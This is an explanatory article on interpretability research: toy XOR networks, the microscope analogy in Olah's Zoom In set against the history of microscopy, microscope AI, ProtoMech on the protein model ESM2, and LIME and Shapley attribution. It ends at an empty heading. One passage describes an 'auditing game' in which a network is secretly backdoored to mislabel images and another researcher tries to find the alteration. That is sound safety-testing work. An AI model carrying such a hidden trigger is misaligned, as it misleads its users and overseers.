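# Interpretability as an Emerging Research Field: The Microscope Comparison and the Tools

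## What interpretability studies and the three kinds of tool

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Instead of setting these numbers by hand, engineers show the program many examples, measure how far its output is from the answer they want, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers until the gap is small. The makers of the resulting model may have little idea what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond recording their outputs.

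Other definitions are wider, and researchers have been slow to agree on one. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a 2016 Nautilus feature, described a workshop panel in which each panellist defined interpretability differently. They agreed that an interpretable model has to be simple, but disagreed about what "simple" means. In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) defined interpretation as extracting any relevant knowledge from a model, including knowledge about the data. By that definition, a doctor who uses a model to learn about pneumonia is doing interpretability, even if they aren't curious about the model itself.

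### A network small enough to work by hand

The building block of a network is the neuron, a computing unit that has little in common with a brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and another number, called the bias. The neuron then applies a fixed function to this sum, and the result is its activation, as Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* explains. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

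A simple example is a network with two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two neurons, A and B, receive both inputs; neurons side by side like this form a layer. Both neurons have weights 1 and 1, but A has a bias of 0 and B has a bias of −1. The output is A's activation times 1 plus B's activation times −2. With both inputs on, A computes 1 + 1 = 2, B computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The four possible cases are as follows.

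| Inputs | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a rule that logicians call exclusive or, XOR for short.

"Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers at a layer, so the activation for the last row is (2, 1). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Neuron B represents the feature "both inputs are on" by itself. No single neuron represents "exactly one input is on", since A is highest when both are on, but the combination A − 2B tracks that feature perfectly. A weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as one quantity, is called a direction. The features and the weights that connect them form a circuit, which here computes XOR.

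These last terms follow the usage in *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying single neurons in image-recognition networks. They traced how one network builds a car detector out of detectors for wheels and windows, and found circuits that apply AND, OR and XOR to visual features much more complex than on-off values. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Barez and colleagues complain that the literature doesn't use "feature" or "concept" consistently, which makes it hard to tell whether researchers disagree about networks or only about words.

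### Why a visible network is still a black box

Anyone who has the little network's eight numbers (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2) can recompute any output. But the description "exactly one input is on" is not obvious from the list. It came from working through the cases and recognising a pattern, which is easy with four cases and two neurons. AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of it, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers."

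A black box in this field is therefore usually open to inspection but hard to understand. The philosopher Chirimuuta defines it as a device or piece of code that turns inputs into outputs without indicating how, and applies the term based on what experts, including the model's builders, can know. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights are like machine instructions that are complete and exact but nearly unreadable. Even simple arithmetic is hard to follow when there is enough of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, a user who can inspect every weight still cannot be expected to understand why the model made it.

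How a network computes its outputs can matter even when those outputs are right, as a second tiny network suggests. We can call the one above the counting network, because its neuron A counts the inputs that are on. In the second, the difference network, A has weights 1 and −1, B has weights −1 and 1, both biases are 0, and the output adds the two activations. On the four on-off cases it gives 0, 1, 1, 0, the same as the counting network. But when both inputs are 0.5, which those four cases don't test, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models. One model can use a sound method and another a brittle shortcut, yet both behave identically in tests, and the difference may show only after release. An early self-driving Humvee designed by Dean Pomerleau drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved. According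 to Scientific American, Pomerleau had to go back to the laboratory and examine the inside of the network to look for the reason.

### "The AI detectives"

By 2017 enough people were working on the problem for a journalist to describe them as a group. On 7 July that year, the journal *Science* published a special issue on artificial intelligence in research. *The scientists' apprentice* (Appenzeller, 2017) introduced the issue and described AI as a revolution across much of science. Paul Voosen's article, "The AI detectives", covered the awkward fact that scientists, whose work is explanation, were adopting tools that predicted well without explaining anything.

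Voosen wrote about Yosinski, then at Uber, who had built software for watching single neurons while a network runs. Nautilus had described a demonstration the year before in which Yosinski sat in front of a webcam, zoomed in on one neuron and found that it responded to faces. Voosen also wrote about Marco Ribeiro, who tested models by altering their inputs; Mukund Sundararajan of Google, who measured how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction; Rich Caruana, who built medical models that doctors can read; and Mark Riedl, who had a network put a game-playing program's moves into words. Voosen likened their tools to the microscope that revealed the cell, and wrote that together they amounted to a new discipline, which Yosinski called "AI neuroscience".

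Yosinski makes the clearest case for a separate discipline in a later talk abstract, *AI Neuroscience* (2019), which argues that questions about how these networks work are not trivial, even though people built and trained them. The connections are so numerous that researchers have to study the finished network by observation and experiment, as neuroscientists study a brain, and this takes a different skill from building a network. The name "AI neuroscience" spread quickly, and by December 2017 *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research for water resources scientists* (2017) was using it for a "vibrant sub-field".

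Barez and colleagues trace attempts to see what networks have learned back to the 1980s, so the field is older than "new" suggests. They describe the early studies as scattered across research communities that often treated them as unrelated, even when the questions and techniques were similar. The field was still becoming a discipline in 2017.

Voosen's grouping of the tools has three kinds, which can be defined as follows.

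- An outside test varies a model's inputs and watches its outputs, without using its internal activations. Ribeiro's method, LIME, hides words or patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a short list of weighted reasons to the results.
- An interpretable alternative model is one that people can follow, used in place of a black box. Caruana's model of pneumonia risk, a generalized additive model, was the example in the article, and the American Mathematical Society's *Shedding light on AI's black boxes* (2017) explains that its users know which factors it weighs.
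- A learned inspector is a neural network trained to reveal or describe what happens inside another. Riedl's network for putting a game-playing program's moves into words was an early attempt.

Yosinski's neuron viewer fits none of the three kinds of tool on the list. It reads activations directly, so it is not an outside test, and it needs neither a replacement model nor a second network. Much of the later field developed around tools like this.

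### Two meanings of "probe"

Voosen wrote of tools that probe a model without penetrating it, but many researchers now use "probe" for a tool that examines a model's internals. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, credit earlier work by Belinkov and others with distinguishing behavioural probing, which examines outputs, from structural probing, which examines internals. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still applies "probing" both to classifiers that read activations and to carefully written questions put to a language model.

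One could probe the counting network behaviourally by starting with both inputs on, switching one off, and noting that the output changes from 0 to 1. A structural probe, usually a linear one, takes more preparation. Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, describe the usual method. Researchers take passages that people have labelled, for instance as violent or not, run the language model on them, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, on those activations without changing the model. Tillman and Mossing also asked the model directly whether a passage contained violence, and found that probes on its activations could do substantially better given enough labelled examples.

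The two methods can give different results even on networks of eight numbers. In the counting network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations, so no classifier reading that layer could tell which input was on. In the difference network, they produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), which a linear probe could tell apart. Comparing the two networks' outputs on the four on-off inputs would not reveal this difference. But the difference network just adds the two activations to get its output, so which input was on has no effect on the answer. A successful linear probe shows that information is present at a layer, but not that the network uses it. Below, "outside test" means the behavioural sense and "linear probe" the structural one.

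### Explaining a model or building a clearer one

Outside tests and learned inspectors try to explain a finished model, while an interpretable alternative is meant to make that step unnecessary. Murdoch and colleagues call the first approach post hoc interpretability and the second model-based interpretability. They also distinguish poor predictive accuracy, when a model fits the data badly, from poor descriptive accuracy, when an explanation misdescribes what the model learned. Choosing a simpler model guards against poor descriptive accuracy but sometimes reduces predictive accuracy. A post hoc explanation does not change the model's predictions, but it may explain them incorrectly.

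People who rely on a model's predictions do not always choose the most accurate model. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. According to Nautilus, the company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business. In the same article, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University objected to post hoc explanation on principle, because a complex model has many possible explanations and a researcher can pick the one he or she would like to be true.

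The American Mathematical Society article makes the opposite complaint about Caruana's method, that a readable model avoids the problem of opaque networks without solving it. The complaint is fair if the aim is to understand neural networks, but avoiding the problem may be sensible for a hospital that needs a risk score its doctors can check.

### Where the kinds overlap

The borders between the three kinds of tool are less firm than the definitions suggest, as integrated gradients shows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in value. The scores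 add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the baseline.

This is in spirit an outside test, since it varies the input and assigns credit to parts of it. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that it doesn't require modifying the network, and that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs always receive equal scores, even if they differ internally. Yet software normally computes a gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers using each layer's weights and activations.

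We can compute the gradient by both routes on the counting network. When both inputs are on, the first input affects the output through neuron A at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1 and through neuron B at a rate of 1 × (−2) = −2, so the gradient is −1. Someone with no access to the inside could instead lower that input from 1 to 0.9. The output rises from 0 to 0.1, which again gives a gradient of −1. But for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, nudging takes about 10,000 extra runs of the network for each point on the line, while backpropagation gets every pixel's gradient in one backward pass. Integrated gradients is therefore an outside test if we sort methods by what their results depend on, but an inside method if we sort them by the access they need in practice.

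Researchers can also use the same methods to score a network's internal features instead of its input pixels. Barez and colleagues note that this use begins to overlap with the study of mechanisms. LIME overlaps with a different category, since the short weighted list it produces is itself a small interpretable model. That model approximates the black box only near one prediction, though, and the black box still makes the decisions.

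## The comparison with the microscope, premise by premise

Voosen likened the tools to a microscope in passing. In March 2020, Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which makes the fullest argument for the comparison. They start from a pattern in the history of science: a tool lets scientists see the world in finer detail, and a new field grows up to study what they see. Microscopes led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography, which works out how atoms are arranged from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, helped lead to molecular biology. Olah and colleagues argue that such tools change what scientists study as well as how precisely they study it. Cell biologists, for example, study cells rather than whole animals.

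They then ask whether research on neural networks has reached a similar, if more modest, point. Most interpretability work at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They propose looking closely at single neurons, and even single weights, instead.

### Schwann's three claims

Olah and colleagues modelled their own claims on those of Theodor Schwann, who published an early version of cell theory in 1839. They summarise Schwann's position in three statements. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms; and cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the statement about crystals was badly wrong. The three claims about networks, which they call speculative, are these:

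- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

They think a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it may turn out to be false, like the one about crystals.

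The summary of Schwann comes from biology textbooks, and Olah and colleagues could not trace its original source. In his book, however, Schwann used "cell theory" for the claim that all parts of plants and animals share one principle of development, the cell, according to *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends*. He used a separate name, "theory of the cells", for the more speculative last part of the book, where he said that each cell has a life of its own. That idea lasted even though it began as speculation, while his mistake was about development, the subject of what he called "cell theory".

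*Once upon a time the cell membranes* describes how Schwann and the botanist Matthias Schleiden thought cells formed. In their account, part of a shapeless substance coagulated into a tiny kernel, and more material gathered around it, as around a seed crystal, to form a nucleus and a cell. In the 1850s Robert Remak found that cells come from the division of existing cells.

The mistake did harm. In 1870 the Chicago physician Danforth complained in *A Glance at the Rise and Progress of Cell Theories* that the authority of Schleiden and Schwann had kept the false doctrine alive for years. *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* points out that Schleiden had generalised from endosperm, the food tissue of seeds, whose cells are not typical. Olah and colleagues ran a similar risk by taking most of their examples from a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1. Bold claims like these are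 useful only if other people test them on different material.

### The argument written out

*Zoom In* is an essay and does not number its steps, but its argument needs four premises.

1. A new instrument that shows a finer level of detail can create a new science.
2. Neural networks have meaningful parts at a finer level than their overall behaviour.
3. Interpretability tools show those parts.
4. Qualitative findings are enough at the start of such a science.

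The conclusion is that the study of features and circuits may become a science of its own, as the study of cells did. The premise about instruments supports only "may", because it is only a claim that closer observation has led to new sciences before. The essay's examples are also all successes. To judge how often closer observation leads to a new science, we would also have to count the instruments that showed finer detail without leading to one.

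### Can an instrument create a science?

Olah and colleagues write that microscopes "languished for around fifty years" until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* (1665), a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Historians of science would accept parts of this story.

Galileo built a microscope in the mid-1620s, and Federico Cesi and Francesco Stelluti used it to study a bee. This may be the earliest use on record, according to *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*. Rebohm (2017), in *Frühe Mikroskopie*, counts about fifty years of research with the instrument by 1676 and describes a shift over those decades from brief looks at particular questions to long, self-sustaining studies. The microscope was not languishing in this period. Ratcliff and Generali (2007), in *Writing the history of "microscopy" in the twenty-first century*, likewise say that microscopes quickly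 became a central tool in the life sciences. Microscopy did gain ground in the middle of the century, though. Marian Fournier, whom Rebohm quotes, ties this rise to the spread of mechanical philosophy, which explained nature by the shapes and motions of small parts and so gave people a reason to look for them.

The years after 1665 fit the comparison less well. Lane (2015), in *The unseen world*, explains that Hooke chose the word "cell" for the boxy spaces in cork because they resembled the small rooms of a monastery. The word described the structure of cork and carried no theory of living things. In the 1670s Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch amateur who made his own lenses, reported tiny animals in water, some of them bacteria. Interest then declined. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, a page on a history website, reproduces a lecture of February 1692 in which Hooke complained that the microscope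 was "reduced almost to a single votary", meaning Leeuwenhoek. Hooke said that most of the earlier enthusiasts had gone and that the new generation thought the subject was exhausted and unprofitable. By Fournier's count, which Lens on Leeuwenhoek also quotes, Leeuwenhoek did about three-quarters of all work in the field from 1685 to 1723.

Schwann's book came 174 years after Hooke's. Mazzarello's *A unifying concept* puts the gap between the first observations of microscopic life and cell theory at two centuries.

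Older histories blame early microscopy's slow progress on lenses that blurred images and fringed them with colour until better designs spread in the 1820s, but this explanation has not held up well. If it were right, a young field with crude tools would need only to wait for better ones. Brian Ford looked again through Leeuwenhoek's instruments and found the results comparable to those of a modern light microscope, according to Scientific American's *Early Microscopes Offered Sharp Vision*. Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, repeated eighteenth-century observations with antique microscopes and found that some could show bacteria. Foland also found that advances in the instrument did not coincide with discoveries in medicine or anatomy. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits reported tiny creatures associated with plague, but there was no germ theory to make sense of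 the sighting, and it did little to change treatment.

Ratcliff and Generali think the lack of standard instruments and the difficulty of getting a microscope were greater obstacles than colour fringes. The Italian physician Antonio Vallisneri did not believe in sperm cells until 1713, when a British traveller lent him a pocket microscope. A July 2026 conference paper, *The Seventeenth-Century Microscope and Observation Practices*, reports re-enactments that tested how specimen preparation, handling and lighting affect what an observer can see. It attributes Leeuwenhoek's success to an improvement in the whole system of observation, including its strong lenses.

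The decline may be partly a legend. Rebohm reports Marc Ratcliff's argument that nineteenth-century microscopy societies, which wanted recognition from other scientists, built a tradition around a few heroes and technical advances and treated the years between as decay. *Zoom In* tells a similar story for a similar purpose, to reassure researchers who worry that others don't take them seriously.

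Cell theory could not have been developed without microscopes, so the premise holds as worded. But this does not show that a new tool will lead to a new science. Observers saw cells and bacteria for generations without understanding their significance, and a catalogue of network features could likewise go unused without a theory of what the features are for.

### Do networks have parts to find?

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether networks contain meaningful features. The network they studied has a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If single neurons are not always the natural units, the units must sometimes be directions. Unlike a plant cell, a direction has no wall around it. Any weighted combination of a layer's neurons defines a direction, so every layer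 with more than one neuron contains infinitely many.

The counting network from the previous section shows the difficulty. Its output is the direction A − 2B, which tracks "exactly one input is on". The directions A − B and A − 3B exist just as much, and nothing in the two activations marks A − 2B as special. We pick it out because the network's output uses it and we can describe it briefly. A sceptic can say that researchers divide the layer to suit themselves and then treat the parts as discoveries.

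The best answer is that a unit is justified by what people can explain with it, and that scientists doubted the cell for a long time too. Mazzarello notes that they found it especially hard to accept that nervous tissue consists of individual cells. According to Maienschein (2023), the Oxford cytologist John Baker opened a series of essays on cell theory as late as 1948 by remarking that several zoology textbooks of the previous two decades had cast doubt on it. Biologists had made a great deal of progress with cells by then. This answer makes the case for features depend on results, however, and Olah and colleagues offered detailed evidence for only a handful of features.

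The significance of finding such units also depends on universality. Olah and colleagues imagine a world in which every species had its own unrelated organelles and proteins, and biologists might study a few important species and ignore the rest. If each network has its own features, interpretability researchers would likewise have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

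### Do the tools show the parts?

Hooke needed a lens to see the structure of cork, whereas the weights of a network are already open to inspection and only hard to understand. This looks like the most damaging difference for the comparison. A microscopist starts with the whole plant and works down to parts too small to see, but more resolution would not help an interpretability researcher, who already has the smallest parts and has to work up to something a person can follow.

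Part of the reply is that microscopes never worked by resolution alone, because observers also had to interpret what they saw. According to Rebohm's summary, the scientist Ludwik Fleck, drawing on long experience at the microscope, thought that observers had to learn from others before they could make out particular shapes at all. Foland looked through the antique instruments and often saw something unlike the printed illustrations of the time, and takes this as a sign of how strongly expectations shaped what observers saw and drew.

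The difference still changes what counts as a good tool. Since nothing in the network is hidden, an interpretability tool helps by leaving things out, and it can leave out the wrong things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) raises the case of a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate one part of a model in a more readable form. A transcoder may look clear but reach its outputs by shortcuts, while the original model uses a different circuit. This failure has no counterpart in a microscope, where a bad lens blurs the specimen but doesn't replace it with a working substitute.

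Researchers who study networks also have an advantage that Hooke lacked, since they can change any weight and run the network again. The comparison with cork therefore understates what they can do. Olah and colleagues base their claim to rigour on this ability, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. *Philosophy of Cell Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that cell biologists also came to depend on ways of manipulating cells.

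### Is a qualitative start good enough?

Machine-learning researchers like numbers, so a drawing of what a neuron responds to can seem unscientific to them. Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and still changed the world. They would judge interpretability as a natural science, by whether its statements about a given network are true and falsifiable, rather than by benchmark scores or user surveys alone.

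Leeuwenhoek's reception is a fair test of this premise. When he wrote to the Royal Society in London about little animals, its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, asked for his method so that others could confirm the findings. Leeuwenhoek refused and instead sent the testimony of eight respectable gentlemen. Christiaan Huygens suspected "illusions of his sight". The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observations and failed. Hooke also failed at first but succeeded on the third attempt. He showed the animals to the assembled fellows and published the method. Lane, who tells the story, thinks that without Hooke people might easily have dismissed Leeuwenhoek as a charlatan.

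Leeuwenhoek also measured the animals he saw. He wrote in one letter that a hundred of the smallest, end to end, would not span a grain of coarse sand, and in another that eighty such grains made up an inch. A grain was then about 0.32 millimetres across, so each animal was at most about 0.003 millimetres long, which is the size of a bacterium.

The Royal Society was persuaded because a second person could see the same thing by following a published method. The premise is sound if "qualitative" means "without a benchmark", but not if it means that an attractive picture is enough evidence. Leeuwenhoek's secrecy also did lasting harm. Lane relates that later microscopists preferred instruments with several lenses, despite their worse images, and forgot Leeuwenhoek's better ones, partly because he had never taught anyone to use them.

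### When the trained model is the microscope

"Microscope" has a second meaning in this field. In the comparison so far, the tools are the instrument and the network is the specimen. In "microscope AI," the trained network is part of the instrument, and the specimen is the world the network learned about.

The phrase reached a wider audience through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), which Olah helped with but did not write. It describes several ways interpretability might make advanced AI safer. One is to avoid building agents, systems that act in the world themselves. Developers would instead train a model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Olah has credited the term to Nick Cammarata, and much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

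A microscope AI also differs from an oracle, a system that people use for its answers. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which is an oracle when people use it for translations. If they used it as a microscope, they would study the knowledge of languages that it must contain in order to translate, and nobody would need the translations themselves. Hubinger quotes an earlier essay in which Olah made the same point about a telescope. Olah wrote that people learn something about the telescope by looking through it, but that the remarkable part is what they learn about the stars.

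This proposal requires more of interpretability than *Zoom In* does. A finding about a network can be correct even if the network is wrong about the world. But researchers can learn biology from a model only if the tool describes the model correctly and the model is right about biology. According to Hubinger, Olah did not expect microscopes to compete well with agents and put more hope in using interpretability to check models before release.

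### ProtoMech, a microscope for proteins

The same technique can serve both meanings of the word. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of its language models. An accompanying article described the method, which relied on cross-layer transcoders, as a kind of AI microscope. In this comparison the model is the organism. A simple training procedure has produced intricate mechanisms in it, much as evolution has in living things, and researchers dissect them. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applied such transcoders to a model of proteins, and their group at Georgia Tech, the AMIR Lab, presents the result as a "digital microscope" for biology.

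Their system, ProtoMech, examines ESM2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. They used a small version with six layers. Each layer contains a block of ordinary neurons, and ProtoMech learns to imitate these blocks with units that are easier to read. It first turns the input x of layer l into a long list of unit activations, and keeps only the few largest:

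a(l) = TopK( W(l) · x(l) + b(l) )

It then predicts the block's output from the lists of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l) + c(l)

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Training on 5 million protein sequences adjusts them until ŷ is close to what the real block produces. Every layer can draw on all the earlier ones, so six layers need 21 D tables. The instrument has about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model it is used to examine.

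Tsui and colleagues tested the copy by training linear probes to recognise protein families from the output of ESM2's final block, then giving the probes ProtoMech's version of that output. They scored the results with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a family or includes proteins from outside it.

| Task and score | ESM2 | ProtoMech, all units | ProtoMech, small circuit |
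|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The small circuits used on average about 150 units for families and 167 for mutations, under 1 per cent of those available. A version that imitated each layer separately scored only 0.50 on families but came close on mutations, with 0.38 when using all its units.

The circuit for protein kinases, enzymes that help control signals in cells, looks like a textbook diagram. A unit in layer 1 responds to the amino acid arginine and feeds a unit in layer 3 that responds to HRD, a three-letter sequence at the enzyme's active site. Units in layer 5 detect the pocket that holds the fuel molecule ATP and a loop that anchors it. The circuit for GB1, a bacterial protein, also changes sensibly in response to mutations. When Tsui and colleagues replaced a tryptophan that is important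 for binding and stability, two tryptophan units switched off and a unit for water-repelling contacts weakened. A mutation that improves the protein switched on an additional unit for inward-facing residues.

This is a good result for a microscope aimed at ESM2, with some caveats. The copy replaced only the neuron blocks. Tsui and colleagues kept the original outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information along the sequence, because errors accumulated when they rebuilt everything. The copy also sometimes outperforms the original. On families where ESM2 scored below 0.5, the ProtoMech circuits averaged 0.43, compared with 0.39 for ESM2. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise. They may be right, but a circuit that outperforms the model cannot be an exact picture of how the model reaches its answers.

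Used as a microscope on proteins, ProtoMech has mostly confirmed what biologists already knew. The researchers named the units by comparing them with existing annotations, and they say that current biological knowledge limits the labels. Confirming known structures is how one would calibrate a new instrument, but ProtoMech has not yet led to new discoveries. The researchers also used the circuits to design protein variants, and ProtoMech beat the layer-by-layer version in 71 per cent of comparisons. Another neural network scored those designs, and no laboratory measured them. A follow-up, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, extends the method to a model that generates new protein sequences.

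The AMIR Lab also claims that these are the first scientific tools whose makers do not understand how they work. Early microscopists understood less than this implies. Ernst Abbe worked out how the wave nature of light limits a microscope's image only in 1873, two centuries after Leeuwenhoek. But microscope users could check a lens against things they could see by other means, whereas researchers can check a unit in ESM2 that matches no annotation only by running an experiment on the protein.

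### Other comparisons and what they predict

Yosinski calls the field "AI neuroscience", a comparison that gives less reason for optimism than the one with cell biology. Neuroscientists have had a clear unit, the nerve cell, for more than a century, but they still cannot say in general how a brain produces a thought. If networks resemble brains, finding their units will be the easier part of understanding them. The comparison does have practical uses. Olah and colleagues borrowed methods and standards of evidence from research on vision. According to Hubinger, Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists, who would find experiments much easier to run on networks than on animals.

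Medical scanning suggests a more modest goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of wanting something like an MRI for AI models. A radiologist can find a tumour without a theory of the whole body. On this view, a tool can leave much of the network unexplained if it catches faults reliably and raises few false alarms. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" with a similar aim. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Unlike a gallery of features, the game produces a success rate.

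Someone guided by physics would look for a few laws that hold across all networks. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and scaling laws already predict a language model's average error from its size and the amount of its training data, without reference to features. If the most useful regularities are of this kind, zooming in is the wrong approach. A physicist's units, such as electrons, are also interchangeable, whereas a curve detector and a dog detector differ at least as much as two kinds of cell. Dröscher (2026) disputes the old analogy between cells and atoms even for biology.

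Olah's own expectations were closer to computer science. In Hubinger's account, Olah imagined turning a network back into readable code that was faithful to the model, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. A biologist would not expect such a complete description of an organism. Olah also guessed that features would become clearer as models approached human level, then stranger as models moved on to concepts that people do not have. A microscopist can at least draw an unfamiliar organism, but there may be no helpful picture or name for a unit that represents an unfamiliar concept.

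## Testing a model from outside by changing its inputs

Outside tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they avoid the problem of naming a network's internal units. A customer could test a bank's loan model this way without knowing whether it was a neural network. Most of these tools are attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction.

### LIME

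Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for people who must decide whether to trust a model's prediction. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME gives the doctor a short list showing that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the lack of fatigue counts against it. LIME produces such a list in five steps.

1. It rewrites the input in terms a person can follow. A text becomes a list of words, each present or absent, and an image becomes a set of patches.
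2. It makes altered copies by removing random words or greying out random patches.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of at most K words or patches. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

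In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy of the input, z′ is the list of parts present in z, and π(z) is the closeness weight of z. L measures how badly g imitates f near the original input. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and in practice rules out any g with more than K terms.

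For example, a spam filter might output 1 only when a message contains both "free" and "prize". A message with both words has four possible copies, made by removing neither word, either one, or both. If each removed word halves the closeness weight, the copies have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the best fit gives each word a score of 2/3. If all four copies count equally, each word scores 1/2. The filter is the same in both cases, so the scores depend partly on the user's choice of σ.

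The weighted sum also fits the model imperfectly. With the first set of weights, it predicts 2/9 for a message with only one of the words, while the filter outputs 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fail when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Some behaviour also can't be explained in terms of the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no list of patches will show why.

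LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone could confirm the fault by counting words, but someone who saw only the accuracy score would have had no reason to check.

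### Shapley values

LIME's closeness weights are a rule of thumb. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, replaces them with a definition of fair division. Several players win a sum together and want to split it according to what each contributed. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the sum. We add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i joins, and average that change over every possible order:

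φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ]

The sum runs over all n! = 1 × 2 × … × n orders of the n features, and v gives the output when only the listed features are present. The spam filter has two features, so there are two orders.

| Order | Change when "free" joins | Change when "prize" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "free", then "prize" | 0 | 1 |
| "prize", then "free" | 1 | 0 |
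| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two values add up to 1, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. Shapley values always add up in this way.

A tester can simply delete a word from a message, but a loan model needs a figure for income even when the test treats income as absent. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common rules for handling absent features. The observational rule averages the output over cases that share the known values. The interventional rule keeps the known values and fills in the rest independently of them, which breaks any correlation between the two groups.

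The choice between the observational and interventional rules matters when features are correlated. Suppose two yes-or-no features always match in the data, each is "yes" half the time, and the model outputs 1 whenever the first is "yes". When both are "yes", the observational rule gives each feature 1/4. The second feature gets credit although the model ignores it, because knowing the second reveals the first. The interventional rule gives 1/2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. This describes the model better, but it requires running the model on mismatched pairs that never occur in the data.

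Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values instead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) point out that SHAP's kernel version minimises the same kind of objective as LIME, but with a weighting from game theory instead of LIME's rule of thumb.

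### Integrated gradients

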